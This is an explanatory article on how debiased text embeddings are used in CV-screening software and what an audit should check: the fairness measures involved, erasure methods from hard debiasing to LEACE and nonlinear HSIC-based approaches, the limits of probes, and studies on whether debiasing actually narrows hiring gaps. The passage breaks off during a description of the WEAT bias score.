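# Debiased text embeddings in CV screening: what an audit should check before they are used

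## What is a debiased embedding, and how is it used to screen CVs?

Employers often receive more applications for a job than their staff can read, and many use software to decide which ones a person will look at. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into four stages: sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening, interviewing and selection. CV-screening software is used in the second stage, when the employer narrows the pool to the people it will interview.

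CV-screening software often turns each CV into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, with similar texts getting similar lists. It then compares the CV's embedding with that of the job advertisement. The embeddings come from a language model trained on vast amounts of human writing, and they can carry information about an applicant's sex or race as well as their skills. A debiased embedding has been altered to remove information about a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination in hiring. "Remove" has several technical definitions, and an embedding can meet one but fail another.

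### Comparing a CV with an advertisement

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model turns an advertisement for a bookkeeper into (3, 4, 0), a bookkeeper's CV into (4, 3, 0) and a florist's CV into (0, 3, 4). The bookkeeper's CV is the better match because its list is closer to the advertisement's than the florist's is. The individual positions in a list don't need to have a meaning that a person could name.

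The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which *From Text to Talent* (2025) describes as prevalent across methods for matching CVs with jobs. It treats each list as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and all three arrows here have length 5. The bookkeeper's score is (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96 and the florist's is (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way.

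Suppose another applicant sends the bookkeeper's CV, word for word, under a different first name, and the model turns it into (4, 3, 1). The score falls to 24 / (5 × 5.10), or 0.94. The simplest kind of debiasing would identify the third number as the one associated with the name and set it to zero in every CV, after which both bookkeepers would score 0.96. But the florist's list would also change, to (0, 3, 0), and the florist's score would rise from 0.48 to 0.80, because in that CV the third number held information about the work.

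A loss of 0.02 can move an applicant below many others when scores are close together, as they can be in practice. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, scored more than 500 CVs against more than 500 job descriptions with three embedding models. CVs from the advertised occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than CVs from other occupations.

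### One CV's path to the recruiter

*Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the staffing company ManpowerGroup that gives a fair idea of what happens to a CV after the applicant submits it.

The software first converts the CV to plain text. If the file is a scan, this may take optical character recognition, one of the techniques used to produce the data in *ConFit v2* (2025). A language model then sorts the text into fields such as role, skills, credentials and education, and writes a compact version for the search. Debiasing can start here with redaction, which deletes or neutralises names, pronouns and other group signals before the text is embedded. Wilson and Caliskan point out that colleges, places and even word choice can still signal group membership. They cite earlier research in which women's CVs more often contained words like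 "cared" or "volunteered" and men's "repaired" or "competed". Such features are called proxies because they correlate with a protected attribute without stating it. The extraction step can also add bias if it drops or rewords experience unevenly across groups. Wilson and Caliskan cut every text at 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save computing, and in a system with such a limit, anything later in the CV can't affect the score.

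Debiasing methods apply at the next step, when the system creates the embeddings. A system like ManpowerGroup's embeds all the candidates in advance and stores the results, so for a new vacancy it only has to embed the job.

The score may be plain cosine similarity, or it may come from a model trained on examples of which CVs count as good matches. Yashwant and colleagues mention earlier systems that learned from recruiters' past actions and application outcomes. The embedding model can learn in the same way. ManpowerGroup trained its model further on pairs of jobs and CVs, and the paper says that a pair can be marked as a match based on, for example, the applicant's progress through the tracking system. If recruiters used to advance one group more readily, the model can learn that preference as part of what makes a good match. Training after debiasing can therefore reintroduce bias that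 debiasing removed.

Embeddings tend to give too little weight to short exact terms such as a licence class, so ManpowerGroup also runs a keyword search and merges the similarity and keyword rankings. Each applicant's score is the sum of 1 / (k + rank) over the two rankings, where k is a constant, commonly 60. Someone who comes 3rd on similarity and 90th on keywords gets 1/63 + 1/150, about 0.0225. Someone who comes 20th on both gets 1/80 + 1/80 = 0.025 and ranks higher. Changing the embedding does not affect the keyword part of the score, which depends on the words in the text. Business rules then exclude people who live too far away, are unavailable or appear on a client's exclusion list. In a city where ethnic groups live in different districts, a distance rule may well act as a proxy for ethnicity. Some researchers propose correcting for bias at this stage instead, by re-ordering the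 finished list so that groups appear in it more evenly.

CVs that score above a cut-off then go onto a shortlist. Wilson and Caliskan simulated this by keeping the top 10% of CVs for each job description. The same difference in scores can lose a group many places or hardly any, depending on where the cut-off is. Finally, a recruiter chooses from the shortlist by his or her own standards, probably with the names visible again.

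Embeddings play a smaller role in some systems. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) uses cosine similarity only to retrieve the scoring criteria for the job, and a language model then scores the CV against them. Debiasing the embeddings would not change the scoring step itself. The first question to ask about a product that uses debiased embeddings is therefore what it uses them for.

### Three things people mean by "bias"

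In 2019, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments. Eight vendors mentioned bias only in general terms, and three referred to a specific legal benchmark, the four-fifths rule. This vagueness matters because "bias" can mean at least three different things.

Bias can mean stereotyped associations inside the embedding, for instance when women's names lie closer to "nurse" than to "engineer". Researchers can measure these from the embedding alone, without data on applicants. Bias can also mean different treatment of otherwise identical applicants, which a tester can detect by changing the name on a CV and checking whether the score changes. Wilson and Caliskan did this by putting 120 different first names on the same CVs. Finally, bias can mean unequal selection rates, where the tool passes a smaller share of one group than of another, whatever the reason.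 US law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment, which is explicitly treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which concerns the outcomes of a procedure that may look neutral.

A hypothetical example shows how a screening tool can favour men even when its embeddings are debiased. One hundred men and one hundred women apply for a job, and half of each group would do it well. Forty of the women and none of the men have a career gap of more than a year. Half of those forty women are suitable. The employer's tool uses debiased embeddings with no trace of stereotypes such as women being nurses and men being engineers, and every name has been redacted from the CVs. But the tool scores career gaps so low that nobody with a gap reaches the shortlist. It shortlists half of the remaining applicants, 50 men and 30 women, including 40 of the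 50 suitable men and 24 of the 50 suitable women.

Swap the names on any two of these CVs and nothing happens. The tool passes the test for stereotyped associations and the test for identical applicants. The outcomes look different on three standard measures:

- The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool passes to the next stage: 50/100 = 0.50 for men and 30/100 = 0.30 for women.
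- The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often: 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 for women.
- The true positive rate gap is the difference between groups in the share of suitable people whom the tool identifies as suitable: 40/50 − 24/50 = 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32.

An impact ratio below 0.8 fails the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for when a difference deserves legal attention, though with small numbers chance alone can produce such a difference. Raghavan and colleagues explain that the employer can then argue that the procedure is valid and necessary for the business, and that a claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative that affects the group less and costs the employer little. In the invented case, the employer would have to explain why a career gap matters, although the case was constructed so that it doesn't.

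Conversely, a tool can penalize women and still have a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. Suppose another tool takes a few points off every CV with a woman's name, but the women who apply for a different job happen to be more experienced than the men. The two effects could cancel, so that the tool passes 40% of each group.

Calculating a true positive rate also takes more information than calculating an impact ratio, which requires only the number of applicants and passes in each group. The true positive rate depends on which applicants were suitable, including those the tool rejected, and the employer never sees those people at work. In practice, somebody has to substitute a judgement, such as a recruiter's rating, which may itself be biased.

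### How many people this touches, and what it costs them

Recent surveys suggest that about three in ten employers use AI in recruitment. SHRM, the US association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed more than 1,700 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. In the UK, *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports 31% for "HR and/or recruitment" among 506 businesses with more than ten staff. Both figures include uses other than CV screening, and neither covers embeddings separately. The much higher figure of over 90% of US employers screening or ranking applicants with algorithms goes back to a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture, and probably includes simple keyword filters.

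The share of employers that use AI may understate the share of applicants exposed to it, because larger employers are more likely to use it. In SHRM's survey, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI somewhere in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Use is also likely to grow. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years.

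An applicant with a low score often gets no further consideration. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and its report *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many are probably letting software make some decisions without meaningful human involvement. According to the report's *Key findings*, efficiency and human review conflicted most when employers were rejecting people. Candidates often got only general information about the tool, or a link to another company's privacy policy. Many employers had not fully assessed whether their process was fair, although many had a procedure for contesting decisions. These employers had volunteered to talk to a regulator, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

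An applicant rejected by one employer can also be rejected by others that use the same screening model. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants for 156 employers. Its tool scores people on online games instead of CVs, but the market is structured the same way. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, and the tool advised against 41.8% of applications. The researchers could not observe the employers' final decisions. They treat the advice as a rejection because no hiring team could have reviewed that many applications by hand, which seems reasonable. Forty-two of the vendor's models served more than one company, so an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would get the same score at another company using it. Bommasani and colleagues note that separate products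 can also reject the same applicants when they share components such as a base model. CV-screening products that rely on the same embedding model would share that component and any flaw left in it after debiasing.

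## What do debiasing methods remove, and what do they leave behind?

In the bookkeeper example, one number held all the information the model had taken from the applicant's first name, so that information was easy to delete. A real embedding spreads such information over hundreds of numbers and mixes it with information about the work, and nobody knows in advance where it is. Researchers look for it with a probe, a classifier trained to predict a protected attribute, such as sex, from the embedding. They collect embeddings of people whose sex they know, train the probe on some and test it on the rest. If half the people are women, a probe that is right 50% of the time does no better than guessing. If it is right 90% of the time, the embedding still encodes sex.

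A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "woman" if the total is above a cut-off. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also use combinations of numbers, such as the product of two of them. From 2016 to 2023, the main debiasing methods got steadily better at preventing linear probes from recovering protected attributes such as gender, but nonlinear probes could still recover them. Newer methods largely prevent this too on standard test data. How much they reduce the embedding's usefulness depends on how closely the protected attribute correlates with what the employer wants to predict.

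### Hard debiasing

Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced hard debiasing in 2016 as a three-step method for word embeddings, which give every word one fixed list of numbers. The embedding they studied completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

The first step finds a gender direction using ten pairs of words, such as "he" and "she". For each pair, it subtracts one word's list of numbers from the other's. The differences point in roughly the same direction, and g is the main direction they share, scaled to length 1.

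The second step neutralises every word that is not gendered by definition, such as "nurse" or "engineer", by subtracting its projection on g:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The product w · g measures how far the word leans towards "he" or "she". Because g has length 1, w′ · g is exactly zero. The method then rescales w′ to length 1, and the product stays zero.

The third step equalises pairs that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It moves the two words to mirror-image positions, m + hg and m − hg, where h is a number and m has no component along g. A neutralised word such as "babysitter" then has the same similarity to "grandmother" as to "grandfather", because w′ · (m + hg) and w′ · (m − hg) both equal w′ · m.

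Debiasing solves the problem if bias means a word's lean along g. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) asked whether gender was still visible in other ways. They tested hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, a 2018 method by Zhao and colleagues that trains a word embedding from scratch and concentrates gender in the last number of each word's list, so that users can drop that number. They excluded words like "mother" and "queen" and labelled the rest male or female by how each had leaned before debiasing.

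The first experiment used an algorithm to sort the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters by similarity, without using their labels. Another trained a nonlinear probe on 1,000 strongly leaning words and tested it on 4,000 others. A third counted the male-leaning words among each word's nearest neighbours and measured how well this count correlated with the word's original lean.

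| Test | Before hard debiasing | After | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Nonlinear probe recovers gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of original lean with male neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same correlation, occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The last experiment tested whether male and female first names, such as John and Amy, lay closer to different sets of words. After both kinds of debiasing, male and female names still differed significantly in their association with career versus family words, mathematics versus arts words, and science versus arts words. The weakest of the six results, for science versus arts after hard debiasing, had a p-value of 0.0467, just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

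The clustering and probe experiments used the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, so the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary words. But the strongly gendered words are also the most likely to do harm in a CV.

### Why neutral words keep their distances

Gonen and Goldberg's explanation is that hard debiasing changes how neutral words relate to "he" and "she" but hardly changes how they relate to one another. The squared distance between two word vectors is their squared difference along the gender direction g plus their squared differences along the directions perpendicular to g. Hard debiasing subtracts each neutral word's projection on g, which removes only the first term.

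Suppose each word is represented by three numbers, and the first is its position along the gender direction, with negative values towards "she". If "nurse" is (−2, 5, 1), "receptionist" is (−2, 4, 1) and "engineer" is (2, 1, 5), then "nurse" is 1 unit from "receptionist" and √48, or about 6.9, from "engineer". Debiasing sets the first number to zero for all three words. The distance from "nurse" to "receptionist" stays at 1, because their first numbers were already equal, and the distance to "engineer" falls only to √32, or about 5.7. "Nurse" no longer leans towards "she", but it is still close to the other words that leaned that way before debiasing.

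Gonen and Goldberg point out that a CV classifier trained on biased past decisions could learn to associate some female-leaning words with rejection, even without the word "she". It could then extend that association to other female-leaning words because their embeddings are still close together after debiasing.

### Removing directions until a linear probe fails

Hard debiasing relies on a person to choose the word pairs that define gender. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced that choice with a search through the data, which they called iterative nullspace projection:

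1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute. Its weights form a list, w.
2. Remove each embedding's component along w: x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w. Now w · x′ = 0 for everybody, so this classifier has nothing left to use.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered embeddings and remove its direction too. Continue until no linear classifier beats guessing.

The nullspace in the name is the set of embeddings x for which w · x = 0. Step 2 uses the same subtraction as hard debiasing, except that w comes from a trained classifier and the method repeats the subtraction many times.

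Searching the embeddings for gender directions removed gender information that hand-picked word pairs had missed. Before any debiasing, a linear classifier could tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy. After the removal of ten directions defined by hand-picked pairs such as "mother" and "father", a classifier still reached 80.7%. Ten rounds of the search method reduced accuracy to 54.4%, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3%, about what random guessing would achieve.

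The method also passed some of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The two clusters no longer matched gender, and the associations between names and careers, mathematics or science were no longer significant. But a word's original gender lean still correlated with the lean of its neighbours at 0.734, down from 0.852. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, which Ravfogel and colleagues expected because they had aimed only to stop linear classifiers from recovering it.

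Removing many directions can also remove useful information. In the same paper, the researchers applied the method to nearly 400,000 short online biographies, which are closer to CVs than single words are. They used BERT, a language model, to embed each biography as a list of 768 numbers, then trained 300 classifiers in turn to strip out gender. A linear model's accuracy at identifying each person's profession, out of 28, fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

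### When the group averages coincide

Linear erasure succeeds when no linear predictor of a person's group can do better than ignoring the embedding. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding.

If all groups have the same average embedding, no linear predictor can predict group membership better than one that gives everyone the same score. A linear predictor gives an embedding x the score w · x + b, so a group's average score is the score of its average embedding. Groups with the same average embedding therefore have the same average score. The usual measures of a classifier's error are convex, so replacing everyone's score with this shared average never increases the expected error. If the group averages differ, a linear predictor can do better than the best constant score by adding a small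 weight in the direction of the difference.

This result turns erasure into a calculation. Let μ be the average of all embeddings, δ the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the embeddings vary together. For two groups, and a Σ that has an inverse, the LEACE formula comes down to:

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The fraction in square brackets measures how far x lies towards one group. Its average differs by exactly 1 between the groups, so subtracting the fraction times δ makes the groups' average embeddings equal. Using Σ⁻¹ makes this the linear edit that equalises the averages while changing the embeddings least on average. If the embeddings varied equally in every direction, the formula would reduce to the subtraction in hard debiasing, applied to centred embeddings, with the difference between women's and men's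 averages in place of "he" minus "she".

LEACE is hard to beat as a way of stopping linear probes from recovering a protected attribute. For a two-group attribute it needs to remove only one direction, while nullspace projection can need to remove hundreds. On BERT embeddings of the biographies, it reduced a linear gender probe's accuracy to chance, while the accuracy of profession prediction fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

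### Four people whom linear erasure cannot hide

Two groups can have equal averages and still differ in ways that LEACE doesn't remove. Suppose group A has two members, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B has two members, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the average (0, 0), so δ is zero and LEACE has nothing to subtract. It returns all four points unchanged.

The product of each person's two numbers is 1 for both members of A and −1 for both members of B. A nonlinear probe that learns to multiply the numbers therefore identifies everyone's group, even though the embedding meets the condition for perfect linear erasure.

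The example also shows that the theorem is about the expected error of trained predictors, not about every possible straight line. Somebody who already knew everyone's group could draw a line between (1, 1) and the other three points, label the side containing (1, 1) A and the other side B, and be right about three people out of four. A linear probe trained in the normal way would not find that line, because it would give all four people the same score.

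Belrose and colleagues doubted that anyone could extend the guarantee to nonlinear probes in general without damaging the rest of the embedding, unless they knew in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, they noted, the attribute could be encrypted in the embedding, and even finding it would be intractable. Earlier nonlinear erasure methods built to defeat one family of nonlinear probes often failed against another.

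### How the newer methods remove nonlinear traces

Two methods published in 2026 have since reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to close to chance. They overcome the weakness that Gonen and Goldberg exposed in 2019, which nullspace projection and LEACE did not fix. Neither method settles the conjecture, because a test covers only the probes that somebody tries.

Both methods rely on a measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. The covariance that LEACE sets to zero detects only straight-line relationships. In the four-person example, if members of A are labelled 1 and members of B are labelled −1, the first and second numbers in the embedding each have zero covariance with the label, but their product has a covariance of 1. HSIC in effect adds up the squared covariances between the attribute and a very large family of smooth functions of the embedding. With a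 suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the attribute are statistically independent, in which case no probe of any kind could succeed.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a small neural network to rewrite the embeddings. The training lowers the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between the new embedding and the protected attribute while keeping it high between the new embedding and the information worth preserving. The network tends to get stuck if it does this in one step. Obliviator therefore alternates between training a network and picking out functions of the embedding that covary with the information worth preserving but not with the attribute. The output of each round becomes the input of the next.

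Obliviator brought the probes down to about chance on all three datasets used to test it. One contained the same kind of biographies, with gender as the attribute, and the other two contained tweets, with race as the attribute. The race labels come from the dialect of the tweet and are only a stand-in for the writer's race. On BERT embeddings of biographies, the best earlier method had left gender predictable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

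Erasing gender from the biographies took only 8 to 13 minutes on a single graphics processor, except in the slowest case, where BERT had received extra training on the professions and erasure took a little over an hour and a half. The loss of information is more serious. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports results for BERT biographies after Obliviator has reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, which is roughly chance for this dataset. Profession accuracy falls from around 80% to about 61% if the method has the profession labels to work with, and to 56% if it doesn't.

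Simai and colleagues' own method keeps more. They train an encoder, which turns the embedding x into an erased version z, together with a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from z and the person's protected attribute c. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

average of ‖x − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ × HSIC(z, c)

The decoder receives the attribute separately, so z has to encode only the other information needed for a good reconstruction. The weight λ sets how heavily training penalises any trace of the attribute left in z. After training, the user keeps z.

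At the same 56% gender accuracy, this method keeps profession accuracy at about 74% on BERT embeddings, without using profession labels. On embeddings from the larger DeepSeek model, profession accuracy is 76% and gender accuracy is about 57%. So on this dataset, nonlinear erasure now lowers profession accuracy by about six percentage points, down from about twenty.

Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of the attribute, then z has lost only the attribute. Training may not meet these conditions, and the proof assumes that everything else about a person is already independent of the attribute. This is false for most CVs, since men and women differ on average in their occupations, career breaks and much else.

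### What a failed probe shows

If a probe does no better than chance, the attribute may still be in the embeddings, because a different probe or more training data might reveal it. After nullspace projection, a small neural network recovered the gender of words 85.0% of the time, while a nonlinear support vector machine, the type of classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. A vendor who reported only the second result could truthfully say that a nonlinear probe had failed, even though gender was still recoverable.

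Akbari and colleagues found the opposite. After they erased gender with a single large network, their neural-network probes fell to chance, but a support vector machine still scored around 80%. When they compressed the erased embeddings to fewer numbers, the neural networks did as well as the support vector machine. The embeddings had still contained the gender information, but in a form that made the neural networks hard to train. The researchers therefore test every method with ten probes (three neural networks and seven support vector machines with different settings) and report the most successful probe's result.

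The test result also depends on which data are used. LEACE makes the group averages equal in the data used to calculate δ and Σ, so a linear probe trained and tested on those same people must fail. On new people, the averages will differ slightly again. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on photographs of faces, for 85 pairs of attributes and four embedding models. A probe's score was how often it ranked a random person who has the attribute above a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. On the data used for fitting, the linear probe scored exactly 0.5 every time. On new faces, a linear probe averaged between 0.54 and 0.55 and a neural network between 0.86 and 0.90.

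A successful probe shows that the attribute can be recovered from the embedding, but not that the screening score uses it.

### Erasure costs more when the attribute and the label go together

Obliviator lost little useful information in some experiments and a great deal in others, and much of the difference comes from the data. Akbari and colleagues showed this with tweets labelled happy or sad. In the balanced version, half of the tweets in each group were in African-American English. In the most skewed version, African-American English made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones. The researchers erased information about race from the embeddings step by step, without using the sentiment labels, and measured how well a classifier could still tell happy from sad.

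| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | With race accuracy cut to 65% | With race accuracy cut to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.38% | 74.83% | 74.53% |
| 60% | 75.57% | 72.94% | 69.62% |
| 70% | 74.16% | 68.75% | 62.82% |
| 80% | 72.37% | 64.06% | 57.82% |

Erasing race lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point when the data is balanced, but by more than 14 points with the 80% split, which leaves accuracy not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

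Akbari and colleagues attribute the loss to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of how race and the embedding are related. The loss can also be explained more simply, because sentiment in this sample carries information about race. In the 80% split, anyone who knows only whether a tweet is happy can guess its dialect correctly four times out of five, so a method that removes all information about race has to remove most of the sentiment too.

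If the correlation between a protected attribute and useful information is an accident of the sample, more representative data would let a method erase the attribute with little other loss, but if the correlation exists in the world, some loss is unavoidable. Simai and colleagues simulated the second case with artificial data in which the protected attribute depended, with varying strength, on one of three underlying factors. As the dependence grew, their method kept the attribute hidden and preserved the other two factors almost perfectly, but it gradually lost the factor correlated with the attribute. If an employer's past hires in a technical job were nearly all men, the label "hired" and the attribute "male" would be correlated in the same way.

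### Hidden in the whole dataset, visible within one occupation

All the erasure results so far concern a whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that this may not be enough, because gender can be undetectable in embeddings across all professions together but still detectable among nurses. For screening, the result among nurses is the one that matters, because the applicants for a nursing vacancy are mostly nurses.

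He et al. have proved that making women's and men's average embeddings equal overall must leave them unequal within at least one occupation. This holds when gender is associated with occupation and the average embedding still differs between occupations.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of women and men, all of them nurses or engineers. Nurses make up 80% of the women and 20% of the men. One number in the embedding represents nursing, and it averages 1 for nurses and 0 for engineers, regardless of sex. The average is then 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, and a linear probe can use this difference to predict sex. To equalise the averages while keeping the occupations distinct, an eraser has to lower the women's values and raise the men's. It could move female nurses to 0.7, male nurses to 1.3, female engineers to −0.3 and male engineers to 0.3. Both sexes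 now average 0.5, so a linear probe can no longer predict sex across the whole dataset. But it can now predict sex among nurses, which it couldn't before, because the women look less like nurses than the men do.

The researchers observed this pattern in embeddings of chest X-rays after using LEACE to erase whether the patient had a chest tube, a treatment that usually accompanies a collapsed lung. Before erasure, a linear model was better at recognising a collapsed lung in patients with tubes than in patients without them; afterwards it was worse. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the best probe still detected the tube with a score of 0.77, compared with 0.87 before erasure. On the face photographs, probes kept more than 90% of their advantage over guessing within each class after LEACE. We can infer little from images about how large these leaks would be for CVs, but the proof does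 not depend on what the embeddings represent.

The conflict also arises with nonlinear methods. He et al. show that if occupation is associated with the attribute and the embedding still carries information about occupation, even an embedding that is fully independent of the attribute must reveal something about it within an occupation. This applies to Obliviator and the encoder-decoder method. They can make it impossible to guess an applicant's sex from the embedding alone, but someone who also knows the applicant's occupation may still learn something about their sex from the embedding.

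The alternative is to erase the attribute within each occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues took a step towards this by training each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. A version of LEACE from He and colleagues equalises the group averages inside every class and keeps the link between class and attribute. In the nursing example, it would keep the embedding in which female and male nurses both average 1. Anyone could still infer that a nurse is probably a woman, but the averages would give no further hint. On the X-rays, this version cut the loss in a linear model's ability to recognise a collapsed lung by about three quarters, from 0.176 to 0.042 on the same scale. Within each diagnosis, nonlinear probes could still recover about as much as they could after ordinary LEACE, since both versions equalise only averages.

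Every method described here except hard debiasing and GN-GloVe requires data on the protected attribute of the people in its training set, which many employers don't record. Erasing within classes also requires enough people in every combination of class and attribute. In the X-ray data, only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and in that part of the data linear probes did slightly better after within-class erasure than after ordinary LEACE. A company with very few female electricians on file would have the same difficulty estimating how their CVs differ from those of male electricians.

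## Does a debiased embedding make the decisions built on it fairer?

Debiasing an embedding sometimes makes the decisions built on it fairer, depending on the method, the data and how the rest of the system uses the embedding. In one set of experiments on sorting biographies by occupation, one kind of debiasing cut the gap between women and men by about a quarter, while a closely related kind widened it by almost a third. Bias scores calculated on the embedding itself do not reliably predict whether debiasing will narrow or widen the gap.

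### How hard debiasing widened a gap

In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a neural network to predict people's occupations from short online biographies. They used 397,340 biographies from 28 occupations, the same collection on which Ravfogel and colleagues later tested nullspace projection. The task resembles screening, because a recruiter who used such a network to find surgeons would miss any surgeon it failed to recognise. For each occupation, they calculated the gap in true positive rate between women and men, then averaged the gaps.

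They compared ordinary GloVe word embeddings with three attempts to remove gender. The first deleted words such as "she" from the text. The second, hard debiasing, neutralised words like "nurse" but kept "he" and "she" distinct. The third, strong debiasing, treated every word as neutral, so "he" and "she" had identical embeddings. The last column of the table gives a linear probe's accuracy in predicting gender from the trained network's final layer.

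| Method | Accuracy on occupation | True positive rate gap | Accuracy of gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing made the network less fair, probably because it made gender easier to detect. About 95% of the words in a biography are gender-neutral, but in ordinary embeddings each is slightly closer to "he" or "she". These small biases vary between biographies and partly mask the few words that reveal the person's gender. Hard debiasing removes the biases but leaves the revealing words in place.

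Suppose a 20-word biography contains one pronoun, and "she" has a gender value of +1 and "he" −1. The pronoun moves the text's average gender value up or down by 0.05. If the 19 gender-neutral words can move it by up to 0.1, the average will often have the wrong sign for the person's gender. Hard debiasing sets the neutral words' gender values to zero, so the average becomes exactly +0.05 for every woman and −0.05 for every man.

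Prost and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real biographies. Women's and men's biographies had heavily overlapping average gender values when the researchers counted all the words, but clearly separate ones when they counted only the gendered words. This supports the explanation but doesn't quite prove it, because the network could use more than averages.

Removing the gender direction from every word was not enough either. Without also equalising pairs such as "he" and "she", the gap was 0.103, still worse than with ordinary embeddings. Equalising the pairs alone reduced it to 0.080. The likely reason is that "he" and "she" differ in more than one direction, so a network can still distinguish them after one is removed.

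This exact failure may be rarer in CV-screening tools that embed whole documents, because they don't handle each word separately. But partial debiasing can still make the remaining signals easier to use.

### Smaller gaps, but worse results for both sexes

Nullspace projection reduced the gap on these biographies when Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023) applied it to BERT embeddings in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*. They squared each occupation's gap, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. The result fell from 15.65 to 12.11 percentage points.

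However, the classifier's true positive rate also fell for both sexes, from 80.58% to 78.90% for women and from 78.70% to 76.77% for men. The gap widened in 14% of occupations, or about four of the 28. Zhu and colleagues argue that debiasing should at least not make the worse-off group any worse off. An employer might accept a small loss of accuracy for a smaller gap, but a suitable woman whom the tool now overlooks doesn't benefit from it overlooking more men too.

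### When training continues after debiasing

Debiasing can also have almost no effect if the model is trained further. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues debiased the embeddings inside RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and then trained the whole model to classify the biographies. They deleted the pronouns from the text first, so any remaining gap came from proxies.

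The debiasing weakened the model's associations between pronouns and occupations, as intended. But after training, the model still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies had originally used "he" as when they had used "she". Even when the researchers applied the debiasing at 50 times its normal strength, the pattern of gender gaps across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original model's. A model that started from random numbers, with no earlier training, developed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.93.

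The biographies used in the final training accounted for most of the disparity. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in women's true positive rate relative to men's. A large reduction in the model's original bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%. Yet balancing the number of women and men in each occupation did not fix the disparity, perhaps because the biographies still described women and men differently.

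### Do bias scores for embeddings predict biased decisions?

It would be convenient if an auditor could measure bias in the embedding and skip the decisions. The most common measure for word embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It compares, for example, how close male and female words lie to words about careers and words about family. For each word w, it calculates

s(w) = average cos(w, career words) − average cos(w, family words)

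The test then adds up s(w) over the male words, subtracts the total for the female words and divides by a standard deviation. A score of zero means the two sets of words have the same association with careers.

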